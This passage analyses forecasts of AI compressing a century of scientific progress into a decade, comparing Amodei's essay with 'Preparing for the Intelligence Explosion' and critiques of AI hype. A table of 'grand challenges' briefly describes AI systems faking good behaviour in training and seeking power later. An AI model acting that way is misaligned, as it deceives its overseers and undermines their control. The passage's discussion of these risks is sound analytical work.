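| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions, probably including depression and schizophrenia | He is not an expert in psychiatric disease, and conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
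| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Researchers may achieve this without being able to confirm it within the period |
| Growth in poor countries | 20 percent a year | A "dream scenario" that will not happen by default |

Amodei argues that medicine is already heading towards his prediction for several diseases and that AI would only get it there sooner. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, so he concludes that people would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would be 87 percent lower after a hundred years, which is consistent with "most". His stronger figure, a 95 percent fall, would take almost 150 years, so medicine would have to improve faster than the trend to reach it, even if AI delivers a full century of progress.

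Past trends give much weaker support to the prediction about lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, mainly because fewer children died. Most children now survive to adulthood, so another doubling would have to come from slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but argues that long trends often continue by different means. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and that certain turtles live for 200 years. Researchers would need to test treatments without waiting a century for results, so he thinks the greatest need may be a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing.

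Amodei is less confident about poor countries, because intelligence is less able to solve corruption, weak institutions and public distrust than problems in biology. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years. His 20 percent annual growth rate combines 10 percent from better economic decisions, a rate several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century, and 10 percent from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's then-current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the 2,000 dollars he gives for the region would grow to about 5,000 after five years and 12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure, which population growth would reduce, is close to China's level when he wrote.

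Amodei wrote the essay to describe the good outcome, but it contains warnings too. In politics, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition, an offer he compares to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace".

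### Whether tenfold is a ceiling

Some later writers have treated Amodei's tenfold rate as a limit and tried to explain it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides research into routine work, which AI can speed up, and new insights, which come one after another. If 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is insight, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of ten. A century of research would then still take at least ten years, however fast AI did the routine work. Liang offers this as an explanation for why Amodei wrote 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months.

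Liang assumes the 90 percent figure and does not measure it in biology or any other science. The paper's simulations take the share of new decisions as an input, and Liang describes them as illustrations of the model, not as proof. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is routine. A century of progress would take at least 20 years if the routine share is 80 percent, but could take as few as five if it is 95 percent.

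Liang considers a tenfold speed-up of the routine work plausible. But even if 90 percent of the work is routine, the overall speed-up is only 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, and a century of progress would take 19 years. If the routine work went a hundred times faster, it would take about 11 years.

The match between the two tenfold figures is also weaker support than it looks, because Amodei's is a minimum and Liang's is a maximum. In Liang's model, people have to supply the insights, while Amodei assumes AI that has better ideas than people do and has them much faster. Liang accepts that AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a researcher could get through a year of insights in a few days. With such AI, the experiments and trials would be the hardest part to speed up, and Liang leaves them out of the model. Liang also holds that each breakthrough in biology depends on the last, while Amodei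 holds that many can happen at the same time.

Other readers thought Amodei's forecast of a century of medicine in ten years was far too cautious. One commenter on an online AI risk forum objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best human experts. His forecast seems to describe a million fast geniuses for a decade, although AI that could do research would presumably build much smarter and more numerous successors. The commenter expected energy production to grow by many orders of magnitude within about eight years of AI overtaking human experts, if people chose to move as fast as possible.

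Amodei had anticipated the point in a footnote, where he writes that powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this matters less than one might imagine because each further gain in intelligence achieves less. Once experiments and other outside limits set the pace, a smarter researcher has to wait as long as everyone else. He adds in another footnote that his forecast is probably close to the fastest change society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so he may also expect people or well-behaved AI to limit the pace.

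The first footnote's answer to the objection holds only if the outside limits stay roughly where they are. Another commenter doubted that anyone could be sure of this, because AI could put far more thought into getting around each limit than humanity ever has. A third suggested that capable robots alone might speed up experiments at least tenfold. These points are hard to dismiss because Amodei himself expects intelligence to find ways around many limits in the long run. He and these critics disagree mainly about how long that will take, and he does not estimate how much experimental time better methods could save.

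### From an essay to a company goal

About a year after the essay, Anthropic released Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its AI model for biotechnology laboratories. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) links the product to the essay and lists its uses as reviewing literature, writing laboratory protocols, analysing data and complying with regulations. These uses were much closer to the research assistant that biologists already had in mind than to the virtual biologist Amodei had described.

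By February 2026, the essay had become part of how Anthropic presented its scientific work. When the company announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, its head of life sciences partnerships, Jonah Cool, told *Fortune* that the essay had inspired him (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*). The article used the phrase "compressed 21st century" in a subheading.

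Amodei had applied the idea to rare discoveries, but Cool applied it to the tedious analysis and coordination between them. He said AI agents could take over that work so that people reached the next experiment sooner. Cool also described a scientist with ideas for 100 experiments and money for ten, who asks AI which ones to run. A better choice could make those ten experiments much more productive, but the laboratory could still afford only ten.

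The tenfold figure also became a company goal. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, discussed the company's plans at a biotechnology conference that year. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) summarises the aim as making the entire research and development timeline in the life sciences ten times shorter. This goes further than the essay's claim of ten times as many discoveries, which could come from doing more work in parallel. Shortening the timeline tenfold requires every long step, including clinical trials, to take less time.

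On 30 June 2026, at an Anthropic event in San Francisco, one of the company's executives said that Claude could now "run the work" of life sciences research. Amodei was more careful at the same event. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* that Amodei said he saw the beginnings of AI as a general scientific collaborator but could not be confident that it would become one. He also agreed with the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, a prominent critic of AI forecasts in medicine, that biology is far more complex than computer chips.

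In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing the equivalent of ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He named three obstacles: what current AI can do, how well researchers can use it, and the infrastructure around scientific research.

This does not refute the essay, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. But only the first obstacle is certain to disappear then. Researchers would still have to change how they work, and laboratories would still need equipment that AI can operate. That September, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed that Anthropic had built its own laboratory for physical experiments. In Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, he says that real laboratory work will remain the final test in biology "for a while", and that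 using AI to automate such work is in its "very early innings".

In August, a month after the STAT interview, Amodei referred to the essay in a post on X, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* repeated the tenfold forecast. He has not said how anyone would recognise ten years of progress in one, but his reasoning suggests a test. If biology now produces about one major discovery a year, powerful AI should produce about ten. Applying this test could take many years, since biologists needed 25 years to see what they could do with the bacterial system behind CRISPR.

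## "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion": the same century as a series of dangers

Five months after Amodei's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also forecast a century of progress in a decade, but they wrote mostly about what could go wrong. They argue that aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than any human to pursue the goals its makers intend) would still leave people with many large decisions and very little time to make them. They were answering people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends on aligning it. On that view, people either fail and lose control permanently, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems.

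### The last century in ten years

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" first presents a thought experiment in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

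If people had also thought and talked ten times as fast, history would have turned out the same, only sooner. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and institutions mostly do not. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology arrives at its real historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. American regulators met to authorise the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because they have to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

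The missile crisis is a weaker illustration than it looks, because faster research would have brought the next weapon sooner but would not have made Soviet ships sail faster. Eisenhower's proposal for an international atomic agency is a better example, since the agency took about three and a half years to set up. If technology had moved ten times as fast and diplomacy at its usual pace, 35 years' worth of weapons development would have taken place before the agency opened.

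### Growth in AI research effort

The forecast depends on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of "AI research effort", which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much.

Since 2010, developers have increased the computing power, or compute, used in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these make training more than ten times as effective each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that all this gain goes into running AI of the same ability more cheaply, which roughly fits the fall in prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) with GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. Companies have also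 increased the compute for running models about 2.5-fold a year. The number of copies they can run therefore grows 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

These inputs are uncertain. The estimate of growth in training compute between 2022 and 2024 has a 90 percent range of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The 25-fold figure counts copies of AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people may disagree about whether research contributions rise in proportion to the number of copies. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the benefits of making AI smarter instead of cheaper.

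"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI research effort as growing 600 times as fast as human effort, which compares an annual increase of 2,400 percent (25-fold growth) with one of 4 percent. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling times, since AI effort would double about every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years, a ratio of about 80. The choice of measure matters for the paper's claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. If each doubling took a hundred times as long, AI effort would double every 21.5 years, more slowly than human effort does now.

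Even very fast growth changes little while AI does only a tiny share of research. The acceleration therefore starts at parity, when AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers and can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and possibly within one. They note that AI went from near guesswork to beating PhD-level experts on a set of science questions in 18 months. But they warn that such tests set clear, self-contained tasks, while real researchers have to choose between directions and may wait days for a result.

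The PDF of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls AI parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming years", while the web version says "within the coming decade or two". Its co-author MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

### From research effort to a century of progress

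More research effort does not produce proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about 32-fold. Dividing by A^2.4 means that further advances get harder as technology improves. If effort grows 4 percent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, which makes it about 3.5 times as productive after a century.

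To fit that century into ten years, technology has to improve by 12.5 percent a year. Research effort could jump 21.5-fold at the start, making progress ten times faster (21.5^0.75 ≈ 10), and then grow 40 percent a year to maintain that pace as new ideas become harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, increasing a thousandfold over the decade.

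Even the conservative scenario, in which AI does not accelerate its own improvement, produces much more than this. AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing. Algorithms still improve 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running AI doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would bring over 300 years of progress. They think there is a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate, but they include it only in an aggressive scenario, where research effort grows 25-fold a year.

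A forum post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* overstates this result by claiming that it holds even if compute stops scaling completely. In the conservative scenario, only training compute stops growing, while the compute for running AI grows a thousandfold. Without that growth, research effort would increase only ten-thousandfold, exactly the increase MacAskill and Moorhouse think a compressed century needs once they allow for slow experiments. When they compare this requirement with the conservative scenario, they also misstate the scenario's growth as "ten billion-fold", although their own table gives ten million. The correct figure is still a thousand times the requirement.

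### Experiments and other objections

The argument depends mostly on how far thinking can replace experiments. To allow for physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate research effort as thinking^0.7 × physical work^0.3, taking the 0.7 from labour's share of research spending. If the number of laboratories never grew, achieving a century of progress in a decade would require about ten times as much thinking as before, which is where the ten-thousandfold requirement comes from.

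In this formula, thinking can substitute for experiments without limit, so a ten-millionfold increase in thinking would raise total research effort about 80,000-fold without one new laboratory. Amdahl's law, with the same 70 percent share, would limit the speed-up to 1/0.3, or 3.3. Neither formula describes a whole science well, since Amdahl's law leaves out work done in parallel and the first formula leaves out experiments that have to wait for each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations, and that people would build more laboratories. All of this would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not measure how much.

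MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a stronger version of the objection, which they credit to Phil Trammell. As AI takes over the tasks that can run in parallel, each additional researcher has less to do, so the speed of progress might depend on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort would then speed up progress only about 13-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in that case it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade. Progress would also reach the 13-fold speed only at the end of the decade, so the average would be about sevenfold, or 70 years of progress in ten.

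"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also argues that overall progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine didn't advance at all. This supports the paper's estimate but somewhat weakens its warning, because new weapons need laboratories and factories as well as theories. The paper predicts that robots will remove this limit too, by building factories and more robots until industrial output doubles every few years or even months.

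Before *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* appeared, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his article, he finds that many of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve rapidly but give no evidence that it will.

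Thorstad's argument is about self-improving AI, so it does not directly affect the conservative scenario. But that scenario also assumes large growth, with algorithms becoming 10,000 times as efficient in ten years while training compute stands still. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in a footnote that algorithms and compute complement each other, so one cannot simply extrapolate gains from either alone over many orders of magnitude.

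*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines the feedback loop that only the aggressive scenario depends on. In some economic models of this loop, AI capability rises towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires the time AI takes to produce a better successor to shrink rapidly towards zero. If that time has a fixed minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the loop to level off anyway, so Ord's result rules out only a more extreme explosion than they forecast.

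### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean the most important developments that such rapid progress would force people to deal with. They discuss AI takeover only briefly because others have covered it in depth. Many of the other challenges are not about AI itself, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why it may not wait for better AI |
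|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems fake good behaviour in training and seek power later | It could happen before people have superintelligence they can trust |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, or enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth | Weapons may arrive before AI that can help defend against them |
| Concentration of power | A dictator replaces soldiers and officials with obedient machines | Whoever seizes power would also control later AI |
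| Lock-in of values | A regime copies its loyal AI supporters unchanged for centuries | Early choices may be very hard to reverse |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they can feel | Early laws and customs may last |
| Space | One country or company takes most of the solar system's resources | Treaties negotiated now may set the rules |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety grow faster, and others copy them | Rivals may agree on limits only before they know who is winning |
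| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can run highly skilled propaganda | Persuasive AI may arrive before AI that can keep it in check |

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" adds a category for challenges nobody has imagined yet, since even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the main developments of the next century.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count the benefits of rapid progress among the grand challenges because people could fail to secure or share those benefits. They expect a century of progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could raise incomes much further. Medicine could greatly extend healthy life. AI could help rival countries make agreements that they cannot verify or enforce today. Richer societies also tend to spend more on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not claiming that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the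 usual pace.

### What people cannot leave to later AI

A sceptic could argue that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over regardless of other preparations, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some tasks can be left to AI or postponed. They argue that people gain little by searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster, and that most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait.

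The clearest counterexample in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is that a small group of people could use moderately capable AI to take over a government or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. The paper predicts that this danger will arise before AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to seize power alone.

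Other opportunities to act may disappear early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits, since both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of them to a 20 percent chance of getting them all. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign such an agreement, and it may have little reason to keep one it signed earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making the commitment credible would be very challenging.

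Some of the paper's proposals are fairly modest. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models, fund research on rights for digital minds, and require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. AI companies could decide in advance what their models should do if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. Everyone could agree on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Those researchers could also form a union while companies still need them, and refuse to work for companies that exceed agreed limits.

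MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance and say that much of it would waste few resources if the explosion never came. This is less true of their proposals for slowing the explosion down. These include having a leading country build a large enough lead that it can be cautious without falling behind, and requiring safety tests before companies release new models. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier, so that software has less room for sudden improvement at the explosion's peak. That would mean accelerating AI research now, which would leave less time for the other preparations.

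### Why the same forecast becomes a warning

MacAskill and Moorhouse differ little from Amodei on speed. Like him, they forecast progress at least ten times as fast as over roughly the last century. They also borrow his phrase "country of geniuses" in their conclusion, which supports the charge that such work repeats the industry's claims. But they derive their speed-up from growth economics, while he based his on the history of discoveries in biology.

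"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also defines the baseline more precisely, as a century in which research effort keeps growing 4 percent a year. Research effort would have to increase about 50-fold over that century, but the paper notes that slowing population growth eventually limits the supply of researchers. Its baseline, like Amodei's, may therefore be too high.

The starting conditions are similar too. Amodei's period of rapid progress starts with powerful AI, and the one in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" starts soon after parity, or possibly a few years later.

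The two accounts differ mainly in the fields they cover. Amodei argues most carefully about medicine, where faster discovery mostly helps people, and he assumes that everything goes right. MacAskill and Moorhouse include every technology, so weapons and surveillance improve along with medicines, and they do not assume that people will handle them well.

Amodei sees clinical trials and regulation as delaying the benefits of new discoveries, while MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow decision-making as delaying the response to new dangers. Slow institutions could also delay the dangers themselves, for example by holding up factory permits. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that any country that waived its permits would soon have most of the world's industry, which would put pressure on others to do the same. Their warning therefore depends on rivalry between countries as well as on what AI can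 do.

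## Whether AI-risk writing takes its premises from the industry

Some critics say that people who warn about the power of AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, have accepted the industry's description of that power, so their warnings work as advertising. A reader can check part of this charge by tracing each premise to its source, but this does not settle whether the premise is true, since both companies and independent researchers can publish figures that are right or wrong.

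### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes it as criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Vinsel's example is disinformation research that repeats companies' claims that their recommendation algorithms can control what people buy or how they vote. Raji and colleagues say the algorithms have little ability to do either. Even Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for profiling voters, was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. Vinsel calls such fears "wishful worries" because they could come true only if the technology worked, or worked too well.

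Raji and colleagues found that most writing on AI ethics skips the question of whether a system works. They studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI product had reportedly failed and caused harm. They also describe a Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and a facial recognition trial on New York's transport network that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent. They reason that AI must work before it can work too well, so they call it "extremely premature" to fear that AI will become so intelligent that people lose control of it.

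Their collection can't show how often AI fails, just as a list of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail. They were also writing in mid-2022 about products already in use, and a forecast about later AI could be right even if all those products were useless.

Criti-hype can also lead to bad rules. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) rejects the claim that software can read people's emotions from their faces or voices. A rule that protects only protesters from this software would leave employers and the police free to use it elsewhere. It would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners redirected attention to the harm such products actually do. This argument is most convincing for technology that cannot work, whereas the dispute about AI that does research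 is about when it will work and how well.

### How "if" becomes "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, makes a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology. He objects to writers who begin with something that might become possible and end with a consequence that people must deal with now, as if the possibility were a certainty. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder.

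Nordmann criticises enthusiasts and opponents alike for spending ethical attention, which he considers scarce, on a future that neither has shown to be coming. He also thinks that debating a prediction makes it seem more credible. In one of his examples, *The Guardian* called a forecast of routine brain implants within 30 years "anything but" far-fetched because it was the most conservative scenario under discussion. Another example, which closely resembles current writing on AI, is the argument that if manufacturers could build things molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, society needs to prepare for global abundance.

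Nordmann accepts some conditional warnings. When someone warns that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues, people ask whether the warming will continue and whether they can stop it. Writers who treat the condition as already met skip those questions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do fairly well by this standard, since they spend about 20 pages arguing that the acceleration will happen and only then discuss its dangers. But they slip at least once, when they call AI parity with the best human researchers fairly likely and then begin the next sentence with "And when that happens", as if it were certain.

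### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) extends the charge to the whole idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, so almost nobody can check them now. This vagueness also lets people present AGI both as the answer to the world's problems and as a threat to human existence, and either version attracts money and attention.

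Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI in May 2023. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus said AGI was not close. Altman had also founded Worldcoin, which offered an identity and payment system for an economy changed by AI. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman was therefore selling a remedy for problems that OpenAI might cause.

This shows that Altman could profit from both the promise and the warning, but not that either was false. The theory also fits almost any behaviour. It covers both investors who oppose regulation and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants to shut down AI development, so it can't be used to tell a sound warning from a sales pitch. Some forecasts do give dates. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of a horizon that keeps receding, but cites a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave a 50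 percent chance of AGI by 2028. People can check in 2028 whether AGI has arrived, although they may disagree about what counts as AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves also names MacAskill as a source for longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern. He writes that longtermists generally see concentrated wealth and power as essential. That does not describe *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* well. In that paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse list the concentration of power among the main dangers and propose spreading data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries.

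### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, without questioning anyone's motives, that utopian and dystopian writers share a picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but over decades, because researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

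Each step takes time. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctors' own diagnoses. Similarly, the benefits of electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

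Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having a technology from using it a lot. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Some kinds of learning are also slow because mistakes are dangerous. Companies have needed more than two decades to improve self-driving cars on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

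Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. It is therefore a serious objection to Amodei's forecast of medical benefits and to any forecast of new weapons that need factories and armies. It applies less clearly to AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own work without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. In the historical examples, people also had to do all the adapting, and the dispute is partly about whether AI could take over some of that work.

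### Where one paper's premises come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite sources for their premises in footnotes. Several footnotes cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and AI performance, or METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Others cite work by Ho and colleagues on algorithms, work by Bloom and colleagues on research productivity, the forecasting website Metaculus, or AI companies.

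| Premise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Where it comes from | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year | Epoch AI | Independent estimate |
| Better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year | Ho and colleagues | Independent research |
| AI of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year | Prices charged by OpenAI and cloud companies | Company data |
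| Compute for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips, and AI companies' revenue | Independent estimate and company data |
| Improvements made after training add another threefold a year | Anthropic | Informal company estimate |
| The length of machine-learning tasks AI can do doubles every seven months | METR | Independent measurement |
| AI solves over 70 percent of a set of real software problems | An OpenAI livestream | Company statement |
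| The first general AI system arrives in mid-2030 | Metaculus | Forecast by the site's users |
| A self-accelerating software loop has about an even chance | Forethought, using published estimates | The authors' own analysis |
| Ten years of fivefold annual growth in research effort brings over 300 years of progress | MacAskill and Moorhouse, using figures from Bloom and colleagues | The authors' own model |

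MacAskill and Moorhouse's main estimate, that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, does not simply repeat company claims. They left out an informal figure from Anthropic that would have raised the estimate to 75-fold.

They do use Anthropic's estimate when they forecast how soon AI might match human researchers. They expect at least one more advance as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2023, and say this would take just over four years at current rates. That figure combines an advance that excludes improvements made after training (a millionfold) with a growth rate that includes them (30-fold a year). If both include them, the advance is ten-millionfold and takes about 4.7 years. If both exclude them, a millionfold advance at tenfold annual growth takes six years. Anthropic's estimate therefore brings the date forward by more than a year, but the forecast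 would still hold without it.

The independent figures also depend partly on what companies choose to reveal. Most of Epoch AI's data on the largest recent training runs consists of uncertain, informal estimates. Prices are public, but a company may cut them either because its models have become cheaper to run or because of competition.

Metaculus is independent of the companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that its questions measure much. Forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95 percent chance of happening by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise that question because it covers only exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a harder question, which requires a machine to pass robotics tests and a two-hour conversation in which a questioner tries to expose it as a machine. A machine could pass both and still be a poor researcher.

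### Whether the premises have held

The clearest numerical check is on algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which is slightly slower than the threefold rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse took from Ho and colleagues but matches the rate in their conservative scenario. Most of those seven years had passed before MacAskill and Moorhouse published, so this is only a partial test of their forecast. Cunningham and colleagues add that a full account would also have to measure how well models perform useful tasks.

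Better AI may or may not lead to faster AI research. Cunningham and colleagues test this with a model of the feedback between the two:

total feedback = a + b × c

Here a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly changes the pace of further improvement by a percent. It also makes AI more capable by b percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up work on algorithms by c percent. If the total effect, a + bc, is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or computing power. If it is below 1, growth slows down unless people add more of either.

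For example, if we take illustrative values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the acceleration dies out. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, researchers have found a to be well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. So even AI that can do all the research may not cause an explosion, contrary to what I. J. Good thought.

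MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of software progress as evidence that doubling research effort usually more than doubles software performance. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself. Both conclusions can be right, though they seem opposed, because better software adds research effort if AI does the research but not if the work is left to a fixed number of human researchers.

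Cunningham and colleagues apply the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over a ten-point rise, gains of 15 percent per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times at 9 percent.

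As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues did not think a self-sustaining acceleration was under way. They call their calculation rough and think the gain per point has recently been rising, so they don't rule one out in the near future. They add that limited human judgement, data or computing power could weaken the loop as it grows. Their result counts against assuming that MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario has begun, but it has little bearing on the conservative scenario, which needs no such loop.

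Cunningham and colleagues have no obvious reason to repeat AI companies' claims, but they are not entirely separate from the people who supplied the premises. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR. His co-author Phil Trammell, whose objection MacAskill and Moorhouse report, works partly at Epoch AI. A small group of researchers therefore both produces and checks much of the evidence. In this case, the paper's estimate did not support the most dramatic conclusion.

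Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up science in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving an AI system's score on a test of AI research, from the broad capabilities that other work requires. A company could improve the narrow ones quickly without helping biologists much. By Amodei's account in July 2026, the general speed-up that both the promises and the warnings describe had not yet begun.

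### Preparing for something that may not happen

A common reply to the charge of hype is that people can prepare for an event without believing it is likely. A precaution is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of causing a billion dollars of damage, a government could reasonably spend up to 20 million dollars on a measure certain to prevent it. Thinking about a technology before it exists also gives scientists some guidance while they can still change course.

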